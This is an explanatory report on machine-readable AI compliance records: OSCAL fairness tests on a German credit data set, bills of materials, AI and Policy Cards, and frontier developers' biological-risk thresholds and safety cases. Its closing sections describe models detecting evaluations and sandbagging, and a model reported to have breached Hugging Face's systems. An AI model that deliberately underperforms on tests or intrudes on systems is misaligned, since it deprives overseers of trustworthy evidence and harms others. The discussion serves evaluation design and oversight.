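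This could mislead software that reuses evidence. A system that runs only TLS 1.0 meets the first rule and fails the second, even though the functional mapping calls the first rule a superset. In the earlier example of bias tests by sex and age, the superset was the rule that required more tests, so evidence for it also covered the other rule. Here the superset is the more lenient rule. Both conventions are reasonable, since the earlier one is based on which tests are required and this one on which systems are acceptable. But a program that assumes the wrong convention will pass systems that should fail.

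NIST suggests that companies can use an accurate mapping to infer results for one framework from evidence gathered for another. Before the credit company does this, it should find out which convention the mapper used and test the software on a pair like the TLS rules, where the right answer is obvious.

### Sixteen properties for AI

In April 2026, Rodrigo Cilla Ugarte and colleagues proposed 16 additional properties that would let OSCAL describe tests of AI systems. Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalítica, which develops the open-source software in their trials. He and his coauthors declare this interest in the article.

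| What the properties record | Properties |
|---|---|
| The calculation | `metric_key`, `operator`, `threshold`, `target_type` |
| When and how to check | `lifecycle_phase`, `evaluation_method`, `evaluation_window` |
| How serious a failure is and what happens next | `severity`, `enforcement_mode` |
| Why the control exists | `risk_id`, `treatment_id`, `policy_id`, `objective_id` |
| Why the limit is defensible | `threshold_justification`, `risk_acceptance_criteria`, `stakeholder_consultation_ref` |

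The company uses `enforcement_mode` to choose whether a failure stops the training run ("block"), sends an alert ("warn") or is only logged ("monitor"). It can use `lifecycle_phase` to apply the same control to the training data, the finished model and the live system. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues built software for the stages before release, but the part that would watch a live system does not exist yet.

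The four links connect a failed test to the reason for running it. If the approval ratio for women fell to 0.65, an auditor could go from the failed control to the planned treatment (reweighting the data), then to the risk of sex discrimination and to the company's lending policy.

The 16 properties do not specify which groups to compare or which outcome counts as favourable, and a fairness test needs both. The software adds its own properties to specify the groups. Venturalitica's *Policy Authoring Guide* uses `input:dimension` to name a characteristic such as gender, and the engineer then specifies in the program code which column of the data contains it. Another company's tool could therefore read all 16 properties and still lack the information needed to repeat the test.

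The files that contain the controls also depart from standard OSCAL. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues call them assessment plans, but put the controls in a block named `control-implementations`, which OSCAL uses in other documents, such as component definitions. In the reference published by the OSCAL Foundation, an industry group, the parts of an assessment plan include a link to a system security plan, the controls under review and the tasks. Other OSCAL software would probably reject the controls files. The team reports checking the evidence files against NIST's schema, the formal description of what a valid file contains, but does not report checking the controls files.

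### Three layers and seven probes

The system has three layers. In the policy layer, a compliance officer writes the controls. In the evidence layer, seven programs called probes record what happens while an engineer trains the model. In the enforcement layer, the software calculates each metric, compares it with the threshold and writes the results file. If a control fails, the software also writes a plan of action with an open item. The engineer adds only a few lines of code to the training script.

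Venturalitica's *Probes Reference* specifies what each probe collects. Several probes use a hash, a short code that is calculated from data and changes if the data change.

| Probe | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The script, the functions it called, its duration and whether it finished | Whether the method was sound |
| Artifact | Hashes of data and model files | Files that the engineer did not name |
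| Integrity | A hash of the operating system, Python version and working folder | A change to the data inside the folder |
| Bill of materials | Installed software packages | Whether those packages are secure |
| Hardware | Peak memory and number of processors | How the model behaves |
| Carbon | Estimated emissions | Anything about accuracy or bias |
| Handshake | Whether the policy check ran | Whether the model passed |

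These records would help an auditor reconstruct a training run, but some of the labels overstate what was checked. According to the documentation, the integrity probe would detect a swapped data set, but the hash it describes doesn't include the data. The handshake probe sets `is_compliant` to "true" as soon as the policy check has run, even if every control failed.

Some gaps would also be hard to notice. If an optional program is missing, a probe runs without it. If a control lacks an input, such as the model's predictions, the software skips the control without a warning. An auditor should therefore compare the controls in the results with those in the plan, because a result of three passes out of three could come from a plan with five controls.

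### The credit-scoring trial

In their first trial, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues applied their five credit-scoring controls to a data set of 1,000 German borrowers. Three controls checked the data before training, and two checked the finished model, a simple statistical classifier.

| Control | Result | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between good and bad credit in the data | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
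| Ratio between the sexes in the data | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Ratio between ages in the data | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Difference between the sexes in the model's decisions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The software caught the failure on age, recorded it as a risk and opened an item in the plan of action. In "block" mode, it would have stopped the training. The published run continued, and the age gap remained because the team corrected only for sex.

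It made that correction by reweighting the training examples. Each example's weight is the expected share of borrowers with its combination of group (sex) and outcome (credit) if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share: w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome). In the article's data, 31 per cent of borrowers are women, 70 per cent of all borrowers have good credit, and 20.1 per cent are women with good credit, so each of these women has a weight of 0.31 × 0.70 / 0.201 = 1.08. Women with bad credit have a weight of 0.85. In the weighted data, men and women have good credit equally often, so the model is less likely to treat them differently.

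The first control appears not to test what its description requires. Its result, 0.429, is the ratio of borrowers with bad credit to those with good credit (300 / 700). But the description in Venturalitica's *Full Lifecycle*, a tutorial with the same five controls, requires the smaller class to make up at least 20 per cent of the data set. The actual share is 30 per cent, so this data set passes either way. If only 180 of the 1,000 borrowers had bad credit, their share would be 18 per cent and the data set should fail, but the software would calculate 180 / 820 = 0.22 and pass it.

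The failure on age may also be less informative than it looks. Another Venturalitica tutorial, *Level 1*, describes the control as a ratio for "raw age", and the column contains each borrower's age in years. If the software treats every year as a separate group, some groups will have only a handful of people. For example, if two of the seven people at one age had good credit and everyone at another age did, the ratio would be 2/7 = 0.286. The article doesn't break the results down by age, so readers can't check whether this happened. Broad age bands with a minimum size would make the result easier to interpret.

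The accuracy control also does not account for the cost table that comes with the *credit-g* data set. In that table, reproduced in Hofmann (1994), accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. A model with an accuracy of 0.795 makes 205 errors per 1,000 applicants, which would cost 205 units if all were wrongful refusals and 1,025 if all were bad loans.

### Recomputing the gender check

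The 0.818 in the results table conflicts with the group rates later in the article. The article gives a "positive rate" of 35.16 per cent for women and 27.68 per cent for men, and the ratio of these rates is 27.68 / 35.16 = 0.787, which fails the test.

Based on the public data, the "positive rate" here is the rate of bad credit. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data set, codes good credit as 1 and bad credit as 2. Of the 1,000 borrowers, 700 have good credit and 300 have bad credit. The overall positive rate must lie between the rates for men and women, and only the bad-credit rate of 30 per cent does.

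The size of each group can also be calculated from the rates. If w is the share of women, then 0.3516w + 0.2768(1 − w) = 0.30, so w is 0.31. There are therefore 310 women, 109 of them with bad credit, and 690 men, 191 of them with bad credit. The rates of good credit are 201 / 310 = 64.84 per cent for women and 499 / 690 = 72.32 per cent for men, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.897.

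The four-fifths rule compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome, so 0.897 is the relevant figure and the data pass. The figure of 0.787 is the ratio for the unfavourable outcome.

Neither calculation explains 0.818. In the tutorials, the engineer tells the software to find gender in the data set's ninth column, which combines sex with marital status. Four codes occur in it:

| Code's original meaning | Borrowers | With good credit | Rate |
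|---|---|---|---|
| Men, divorced or separated | 50 | 30 | 60.00% |
| Women, divorced, separated or married | 310 | 201 | 64.84% |
| Men, single | 548 | 402 | 73.36% |
| Men, married or widowed | 92 | 67 | 72.83% |

The lowest rate divided by the highest is 60.00 / 73.36 = 0.818, which matches the figure in the results table. The software therefore probably compared divorced men with single men and reported the result as a check on gender. Women had neither the lowest rate nor the highest, so they did not affect the result.

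The UCI Machine Learning Repository also hosts a corrected version of the data set, *South German Credit*. According to its documentation, nobody can recover a borrower's sex from this column. One code covers single men as well as women who are or have been married, so none of the three ratios (0.818, 0.787 and 0.897) reliably compares men with women.

The results file was nevertheless valid OSCAL. A schema can require that a result has an identifier, a description and a date, but it can't detect that a column labelled "gender" contains marital status. An auditor who read only the controls would not notice either, because the link between "gender" and the ninth column was in the engineer's code.

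Better records would make such errors easier to catch. For each fairness test, the credit company could store the definition of each group, how many people it contains, how many of them had the favourable outcome, and the formula. Any recipient could then recalculate the ratio from "201 of 310" and "499 of 690", and software could reject a file whose figures disagree. The company should also record which column it used and what the codes in that column mean.

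The same care is needed when software turns the results into a document. In Venturalitica's *60-Second Quickstart*, the test output gives the age ratio as 0.286, but the sample text for the AI Act's technical documentation further down gives 0.36. A language model drafts that documentation in this system, so a simple program should insert the figures or check them against the results file afterwards.

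### The medical imaging trial

In the second trial, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues applied the same software to a published model that identifies 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The controls covered three measures of how well the model outlines and detects these structures, broken down by patients' age and gender. The software produced 37 rows of results and listed 47 software packages that the system depends on.

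This trial shows that the approach also works with a large image model trained by someone else. The article doesn't give the thresholds or report how many of the 37 rows passed, so the trial provides no evidence about the model's quality. No outside auditor or regulator used the files in either trial. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues acknowledge that authorities would first have to recognise the format and the public would need a more readable version.

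### Bills of materials and CycloneDX attestations

A software bill of materials lists the components of a product. If someone discovers a security flaw in a statistics library, the credit company can search its bills of materials to find which versions of the model use that library.

The two main formats for a bill of materials are CycloneDX and SPDX. Iorga and Nguyen describe CycloneDX as lighter and more popular for analysing vulnerabilities, and SPDX as stronger on software licences. In their comparison, SPDX can't record security controls, CycloneDX can to a limited extent, and OSCAL can fully, but OSCAL has no place for licences and needs extensions to list components and their dependencies. Iorga and Nguyen, who both work on OSCAL at NIST, conclude that companies should link an OSCAL file to a bill of materials instead of choosing between them. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues did this with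 CycloneDX in their trials.

Both formats now cover AI. CycloneDX can include a model card, which is a short description of a model with its performance and fairness results. SPDX 3.0 has separate sections for AI models and data sets. The company could record its ratio of 0.85 in either format, but a bill of materials alone would not show which legal requirement the ratio supports or whether the ratio is high enough.

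CycloneDX attestations, introduced in version 1.6 in 2024, come closer to doing this. The company lists the requirements of a standard, makes claims about each one and attaches evidence. It can also attach counter-evidence, such as the ratio of 0.70 for young applicants, to its claim that the model treats groups fairly. It then scores from 0 to 1 how fully it conforms to each requirement and how confident it is in that assessment, and gives its reasons.

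These scores can express partial compliance, which an OSCAL finding can't do directly. But unless everyone calculates them the same way, one supplier's 0.7 may describe the same situation as another's 0.9. Attestations suit a software supplier that already sends its customers CycloneDX files and wants to add its compliance claims to them. OSCAL is better for a detailed record of the assessment, because it has separate documents for the plan, the results and the follow-up.

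### AI Cards and risk ontologies

Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues proposed AI Cards in 2024 to document AI systems for the AI Act. Each card describes one intended use of a system, including its context and how its risks are managed. The card has a visual summary for people and a version that software can read. Their worked example is a system that monitors students during online exams.

The software version relies on ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that define concepts and the relations between them. One of these, the AI Risk Ontology, links the source of a risk to its consequences, the people affected and the controls. The credit company could link its model's reliance on regular monthly income to its rejection of self-employed women's applications and their loss of access to credit. If it did this for all its products, it could search for every system whose risks affect the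 self-employed, even if engineers had described those risks in different words.

The ontology can also help a company use a system's field of use, purpose, capability, user and the people it affects to decide whether the system is high-risk. If Cilla Ugarte and colleagues had recorded their CT system's purpose this way, as "outline anatomical structures", they might have noticed that a category for deciding who receives public benefits did not fit.

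AI Cards describe systems and risks in more detail than OSCAL does. They do not set out a procedure for running tests and tracking failures, so a company would still need another format for that. They also take skill to prepare, because someone has to assign each fact to the right concept, and two people may choose different concepts for the same fact. AI Cards began as a research proposal, so a supplier should ask whether its customers can read them before investing in the format.

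### Rules and records for AI agents

Juraj Mavračić proposed Policy Cards in 2025 for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending messages or querying databases. A card accompanies the agent and lists what the agent may do, must not do and must do in certain situations, and what evidence it must keep. The card can also link these rules to the AI Act, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001.

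Suppose the credit company adds an agent that collects documents from applicants. Its Policy Card might allow the agent to request payslips, forbid it to ask for medical records, and require a person's approval before it closes an application. Software can check whether the card has a valid structure. The company also needs a program that intercepts the agent's actions to enforce the rules, because the agent may not follow written instructions. A Policy Card adds little to an ordinary OSCAL control for the scoring model, which only calculates a number.

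A card contains the rules, and telemetry, the time-stamped records that software produces as it runs, can show whether the agent followed them. Tools such as Traccia base compliance evidence on these records. For example, they could show that the document-collecting agent requested a payslip at 10:02 and was blocked when it tried to open a medical file at 10:03.

Such records are made closer to the events than a report written months later, and they would help with the AI Act's logging duties. But they accumulate quickly and may contain personal data about applicants, and somebody has to decide which events count as evidence for which control. Telemetry covers only what the engineers chose to record, so the lack of a recorded violation may just mean that nobody was monitoring that action.

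### The Cloud Security Alliance's control bundle

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, offers a ready-made list of controls for AI in its AI Controls Matrix. Its *AICM Machine Readable Bundle (JSON/YAML/OSCAL)* (2026), released in August, contains the controls, a security questionnaire for suppliers and implementation guidance. All three come in OSCAL, plain JSON and YAML.

With the bundle, the credit company doesn't have to type the controls into a catalogue itself, but it still has to set thresholds, run tests and supply the evidence. A bank could send the questionnaire to all its suppliers and compare the answers automatically.

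The bundle also contains mappings to other frameworks, but only in plain JSON and YAML. OSCAL's mapping model had already existed for almost eight months when the bundle came out. A company that wants to keep everything in OSCAL has to convert the mappings itself, and should check during the conversion that each row has a relation and a rationale.

### Choosing a format

Most companies will need more than one of these formats. The credit company could take controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, record its tests in OSCAL and attach a CycloneDX bill of materials. It should first ask its banks and auditors what their software accepts, because a detailed file is of little use to a customer who can only open a spreadsheet.

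| Need | Format | Main users | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a control from its text to test results and repairs | OSCAL | Security teams, assessors and makers of compliance software | No standard fields for AI metrics |
| Run fairness and accuracy tests during training | OSCAL with the 16 properties | Engineers who use Venturalítica's software | Doesn't define the groups or the favourable outcome |
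| Find which products contain a faulty component | CycloneDX bill of materials | Software developers and security teams | Limited support for controls |
| Track software licences | SPDX | Software developers and legal teams | No support for security controls |
| Send customers compliance claims with evidence for and against | CycloneDX attestations | Suppliers that already use CycloneDX | Scores may not be comparable between suppliers |
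| Describe a system's purpose, context and risks for the AI Act | AI Cards | Researchers and documentation specialists | No procedure for tests and repairs |
| State what an AI agent may and must not do | Policy Cards | Developers of AI agents | Needs separate software to enforce the rules |
| Show what a system did in operation | Telemetry-based records, such as Traccia | Teams that run live AI systems | Covers only the recorded events |
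| Start from an existing list of AI controls | Cloud Security Alliance bundle | Cloud suppliers and their customers | Contains no evidence; mappings are not in OSCAL |

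## Safety evidence under frontier developers' own policies

The credit company can check most of its claims by comparing a number with a threshold. Developers of the most capable models have to support harder claims, such as that a chatbot won't help someone build a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, and each developer has written its own definition of the danger. Developers used to decide for themselves what to publish about it, but rules in the EU and two US states now require them to publish some of this information.

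### What developers must publish or file

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers, and the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet them. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers can show compliance in other ways. A developer that signs the code writes a framework for managing systemic risk. Before putting a model on the market, it also sends a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose models. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that an assessment is due at least every 12 months.

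California's SB 53 addresses similar matters by statute. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, catastrophic risk assessments and incident reports among its requirements. According to the bill's digest on CalMatters, a large developer must also implement the framework it publishes, so a company's policy commitments can become legal duties. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. An analysis for the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency.

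New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January. It gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so the act's requirements may become more detailed than California's.

| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary; the EU has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
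| Heaviest duties fall on | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| To publish | A summary of the framework, where needed | The framework and a transparency report for each new model | The framework |
| To file | The framework and model reports | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments; incident reports | Disclosures about the developer; incident reports |
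| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The New York figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law firm Davis Polk describes the duty to file disclosures and confirms that large developers must follow the frameworks they publish.

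Two clauses in SB 53 let developers avoid some duplicate reporting. A developer can include the information for its transparency report in a larger document, such as a system card (the report that developers usually publish with a new model). California's Office of Emergency Services can also designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to the state's, in which case a developer that follows the federal rule also complies with the state's. Neither clause allows a developer to send California its EU model report instead of a risk assessment.

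Without such a clause, a developer can still write one document that satisfies several laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework California requires and the public summary that goes with the EU code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws first on the EU code and then on SB 53. One document can work because both authorities ask the company to describe how it manages risk, and the same description can be true for both.

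Crosswalks work less well for definitions. In its governance framework, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its own safety policy, limits "severe harm" to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves the statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. An attack that killed 200 people would count under the first definition but not under the second or, probably, the third. A crosswalk that linked all three under "catastrophic risk" would hide these differences.

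### Biological weapons in three policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for models that could help relatively unskilled people acquire such a weapon. The Google DeepMind entries below come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
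| What the model does | Significantly helps them create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Gives meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | Gives enough help in reference scenarios to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
| How the company decides | An argument in a periodic Risk Report, with no test fixed in advance | Quick tests with preset performance levels, then expert red-teaming and an overall judgement | Early-warning tests with an alert level, then further assessment |
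| Safeguards triggered | Filters on the model's input and output, access controls, continual attempts to break the filters, and security for the model's files | Safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls, both at the company's "High" standard | A safety case before general release, and stronger security for the model's files |

Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher threshold, for novel weapons. Anthropic's applies if a model could replace the specialist, one of a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold applies if a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention once someone has connected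 it to suitable equipment.

Comparing the models that would cross these thresholds helps to map them. One threshold is a subset of another if every model that crosses the first also crosses the second.

| Pair | Relation | Model that would cross only one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lower threshold and OpenAI's High | Intersects with | One that helps a novice create a known agent but not deploy it would cross only OpenAI's; one that helps a novice obtain and deploy an existing weapon would cross only Anthropic's |
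| Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's High | Intersects with | One that helps only trained people with modest resources would cross only Google DeepMind's |
| Anthropic's higher threshold and OpenAI's Critical | Subset of, or intersects with | One that makes a known, regulated agent without human help would cross only OpenAI's |
| OpenAI's High and Tier 2 of its governance framework | Equal | None, since the wording is the same |

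The third row has two possible answers because the well-funded team described in Anthropic's threshold includes people with recent doctorates, and OpenAI doesn't define "expert" in its table of thresholds. If these people count as experts, any model that crosses Anthropic's threshold also crosses OpenAI's. If only leading specialists count, some models could cross only Anthropic's. A mapper would have to ask OpenAI which meaning it intends.

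Even a correct crosswalk row can mislead readers about what a developer will do once a model reaches a threshold. When a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company's 2025 policy requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to respond to its own higher threshold by extending its existing protections to more uses and advising policymakers on early detection. It also recommends much stronger security at that point, but as a goal for the whole industry that it can't commit to alone.

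The "equal" row has the same problem. OpenAI copied the wording of its High and Critical thresholds into Tiers 2 and 3 of the governance framework. But the framework's general rule, which applies to every tier, is only that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The instruction to halt development appears only in the older policy, so software that treated the two documents as interchangeable because their thresholds match would lose that instruction.

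The policies also use different baseline dates. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices relative to the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic compares work on novel weapons with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Most crosswalks have no field for the baseline date, though one would be easy to add.

### When the authors revise their thresholds

A company can change its policy much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Anthropic (2026) lists the versions of its policy on a public page. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and in May it revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The July update was the fifth version in less than five months. It changed the threshold for automated research but not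 the biological thresholds.

The February rewrite also changed what an assessor can check. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first policy, from 2023, tied capability levels to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The company now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument that a developer should be able to make. Such an argument is much harder to put in a catalogue of controls than a list of safeguards is. Anthropic also dropped the unconditional promise to pause, on the grounds that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

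OpenAI also plans to revise its policy, the Preparedness Framework. It announced the revision in August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after one of its models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and a forthcoming model appeared to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun.

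OpenAI then released the model, which it describes in the GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026) as its most capable broadly deployed model and the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The release does not necessarily breach the 2025 policy, because the halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But anyone whose crosswalk had summarised the consequence of "Critical" as "halt development" would not have expected the release. The crosswalk entry for biology should include the condition that ends the halt, the version of the policy and the date.

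### A safety case for one claim

A safety case sets out the reasons to believe that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wants some structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new abilities emerge in AI models at each level of capability.

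Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives novices no serious help in making a known biological weapon. The developer recruits 60 people with a basic technical background and gives them a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. Half use the model with its safeguards removed, and the rest work without the model. Nine of the 30 people with the model succeed (30 per cent), compared with 6 of the 30 without it (20 per cent).

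| Part of the safety case | Content | A file can hold | Needs expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Version 7.1 gives novices no serious help towards a known biological weapon | The model version and the wording of the claim | What counts as "serious" |
| Argument | People who had the model did about as well on the task as people who didn't | The links from the claim to the results | Whether the results support the claim |
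| Evidence: the test | A harmless task with similar skills | The task's version, the instructions and the marking scheme | Whether it resembles the dangerous work closely enough |
| Evidence: prompting effort | Safeguards removed, two days of access, training in how to use the model | Settings, tools, time and number of attempts | Whether a determined person would get more out of the model |
| Evidence: the result | 9 of 30 against 6 of 30 | Both counts, the difference and its interval | Whether a difference of that size matters |
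| Assumption | Novices still can't easily get into a suitable laboratory | The assumption, its source and a review date | Whether it is true, and for how long |

The difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70 / 30 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 30) = 0.111, so the 95 per cent interval runs from −12 to +32 points. The trial is compatible with a model that makes no difference and with one that more than doubles the success rate. Reporting only "no significant difference" is accurate, but it gives very little support to the claim.

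A trial with 300 people in each group and the same success rates would narrow the interval to 3 to 17 points, which would show that the model helps. Whether that help is "serious" depends on a limit that the developer should have set beforehand, just as the credit company had to set its minimum approval ratio before testing. With a limit of 20 points, only the large trial would support the claim that the model doesn't give serious help. With a limit of 5 points, neither trial would support it.

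Under its policy for results like the small trial's, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. The developer then needs a different safety case, which claims that the released product gives novices no serious help because filters block dangerous requests and security controls stop thieves from copying the unprotected model. Results on how well the filters withstand attack replace the novice trial as the main evidence.

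Safety cases for current models increasingly have to take this second form. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* announced that the company expected its upcoming models to reach the High threshold, and Anthropic has committed to maintain or improve the protections it built for its own lower threshold. One reliable way past a model's filters may suddenly defeat the safeguards argument, though it wouldn't affect an argument that the model can't help. The file therefore needs an expiry date and a link to the monitoring that would reveal such a bypass.

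The assumption about laboratories affects both versions. OpenAI describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. If commercial laboratories began running experiments for anyone who ordered them online, the claim would become much weaker, even though every number in the file would still be correct.

The comparison with 2021 tools is also hard to make in practice, because search engines now use language models to answer many questions. If the control group can use today's search engines, it already has some AI help, and the trial will underestimate how much the new model adds compared with 2021. The developer could restrict the control group to older tools, and should at least record which tools it used.

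OSCAL, the format the credit company uses to store its tests, can hold the measurements and link them to a conclusion. CycloneDX attestations are closer to a safety case, since they have fields for claims, evidence and counter-evidence. In either format, most of the argument would be ordinary text. A program could check that each claim has some evidence and that no assumption is past its review date, but an expert in biology would have to decide whether the argument is sound.

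### Record formats for evaluations

Three more specialised formats record how someone tested a model. They serve different purposes, and a developer could use all three for the same test.

| Format | What it is | What it asks for | What it can leave unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect log | A file that Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing tool, writes during each run | The task, model, settings, status of the run and scores, and normally every question, answer and tool call | Why the test matters and what a dangerous score would be |
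| Every Eval Ever | A shared schema for results from different testing tools, from a research coalition called EvalEval | The source of the result, who ran the test, the model, the metric and the score | The interval and the prompting settings, which have fields but are optional |
| STREAM | A checklist for published reports, first written for chemical and biological tests | The threat, how the test works, the prompting effort, the model's and people's performance, and how the results affected the decision | Anything that requires software to compare reports, since it prescribes no data format |

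An Inspect log contains the most detail. If someone doubts a score of 62 per cent, they can open the log and read the answers that the grading program marked as correct. They can also see whether the run finished or stopped with an error after the easiest questions. Inspect creates the log automatically, so engineers don't have to reconstruct their settings from memory.

Every Eval Ever makes results from different tools easier to collect and compare. One laboratory may use Inspect, another its own software, and a third may publish only a table of scores. If all three results are in the same schema, a researcher can search for every score a given model achieved on a given test. Knowing who ran the test is also useful, because a developer has more to gain from a reassuring result than an outsider does.

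STREAM comes closest to what a safety case needs. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it in 2025 so that reports would contain enough detail for outsiders to judge how rigorous a test was. A score of 62 per cent means little unless the reader knows how experts and novices scored on the same questions and what score would have alarmed the developer.

Evaluation results depend partly on prompting effort, which researchers call elicitation. Suppose a model solves a difficult task in 10 per cent of attempts. If testers give it ten independent attempts and count the best one, it succeeds about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^10). A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts could take these figures for results from two different models. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts,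 but it judged the risk of having seriously underestimated its models to be low. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Recent system cards and the policies behind them only partly meet this checklist. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has dated notes on changes since release, which help readers tell which version a statement refers to, and it explains plainly what the Critical rating means. Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to cover the threats, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and the reasoning that connects them. It doesn't specifically require human baselines, the number of attempts or an interval for each score, so a report could follow the policy and still omit these, all of which a reader of the novice trial would need. OpenAI's governance framework mentions preset performance levels for its quick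 tests but doesn't give the figures for biology, so a reader can't tell from the framework how close a model came to them.

Developers have a good reason to withhold some of this. A complete log of a test of a model's biological weapons knowledge would contain dangerous questions and, if the model did well, dangerous answers. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact its public reports for public safety, but also to protect trade secrets, and it discloses that each redaction exists. The policy requires an outside review of the fuller version only when the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and omits information that a reader would need to assess the conclusions. It wouldn't require that review for a heavily redacted report on biology alone, although the trust that helps govern the company can ask for one.

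A sensible compromise would be to publish the summary fields and let a few trusted reviewers see the log. The public file could include the counts, intervals, baselines and number of attempts without revealing any hazardous questions.

### What a perfect record would prove

Even if the developer fills in every field correctly and an outsider confirms that the test ran as stated, the record proves only that this version of the model produced these answers under these conditions. To conclude anything about a real novice who wants to build a weapon, a reader also has to assume that the model would behave the same way outside the test.

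The assumption that models behave in tests as they usually do is becoming harder to defend. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. OpenAI sets out three tiers for loss of control in its governance framework. Its example for the lowest tier is a model that can work out, if prompted, that it is in a test, and may subtly underperform when told to. A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better than usual, so even an accurate record of the test might not show how it usually behaves.

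A model that suspects it is being tested distorts the result only if the suspicion changes how it behaves. To distort a test of biological knowledge, it would have to give worse answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

But if a model suspects a test in most runs, its developer has few runs left for checking how it behaves when it doesn't. Suppose a developer runs 100 scenarios and sees no bad behaviour, but in 96 of them the model mentioned that it might be in a test. With no failures in 96 independent runs, the developer could rule out a failure rate above about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but the other four runs rule out only rates above about 53 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). The model may also have suspected a test in those four runs without writing it down.

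A developer could add a field to its evaluation records for the share of runs in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, and report the results of those runs separately. For suspected sandbagging, OpenAI's 2025 policy suggests finding a way of prompting that overcomes it, or basing decisions on a cautious estimate of the highest score the model could have achieved. If the developer uses an estimate, the file should also contain the measured score, because the estimate is a judgement and other experts may disagree with it.

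### Perplexity as a shared measure

If thresholds written in words don't match, developers could in principle agree on a numerical threshold and require adequate safeguards from any laboratory whose model crosses it. Perplexity is one candidate measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word). If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

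perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This is equivalent, on average, to choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

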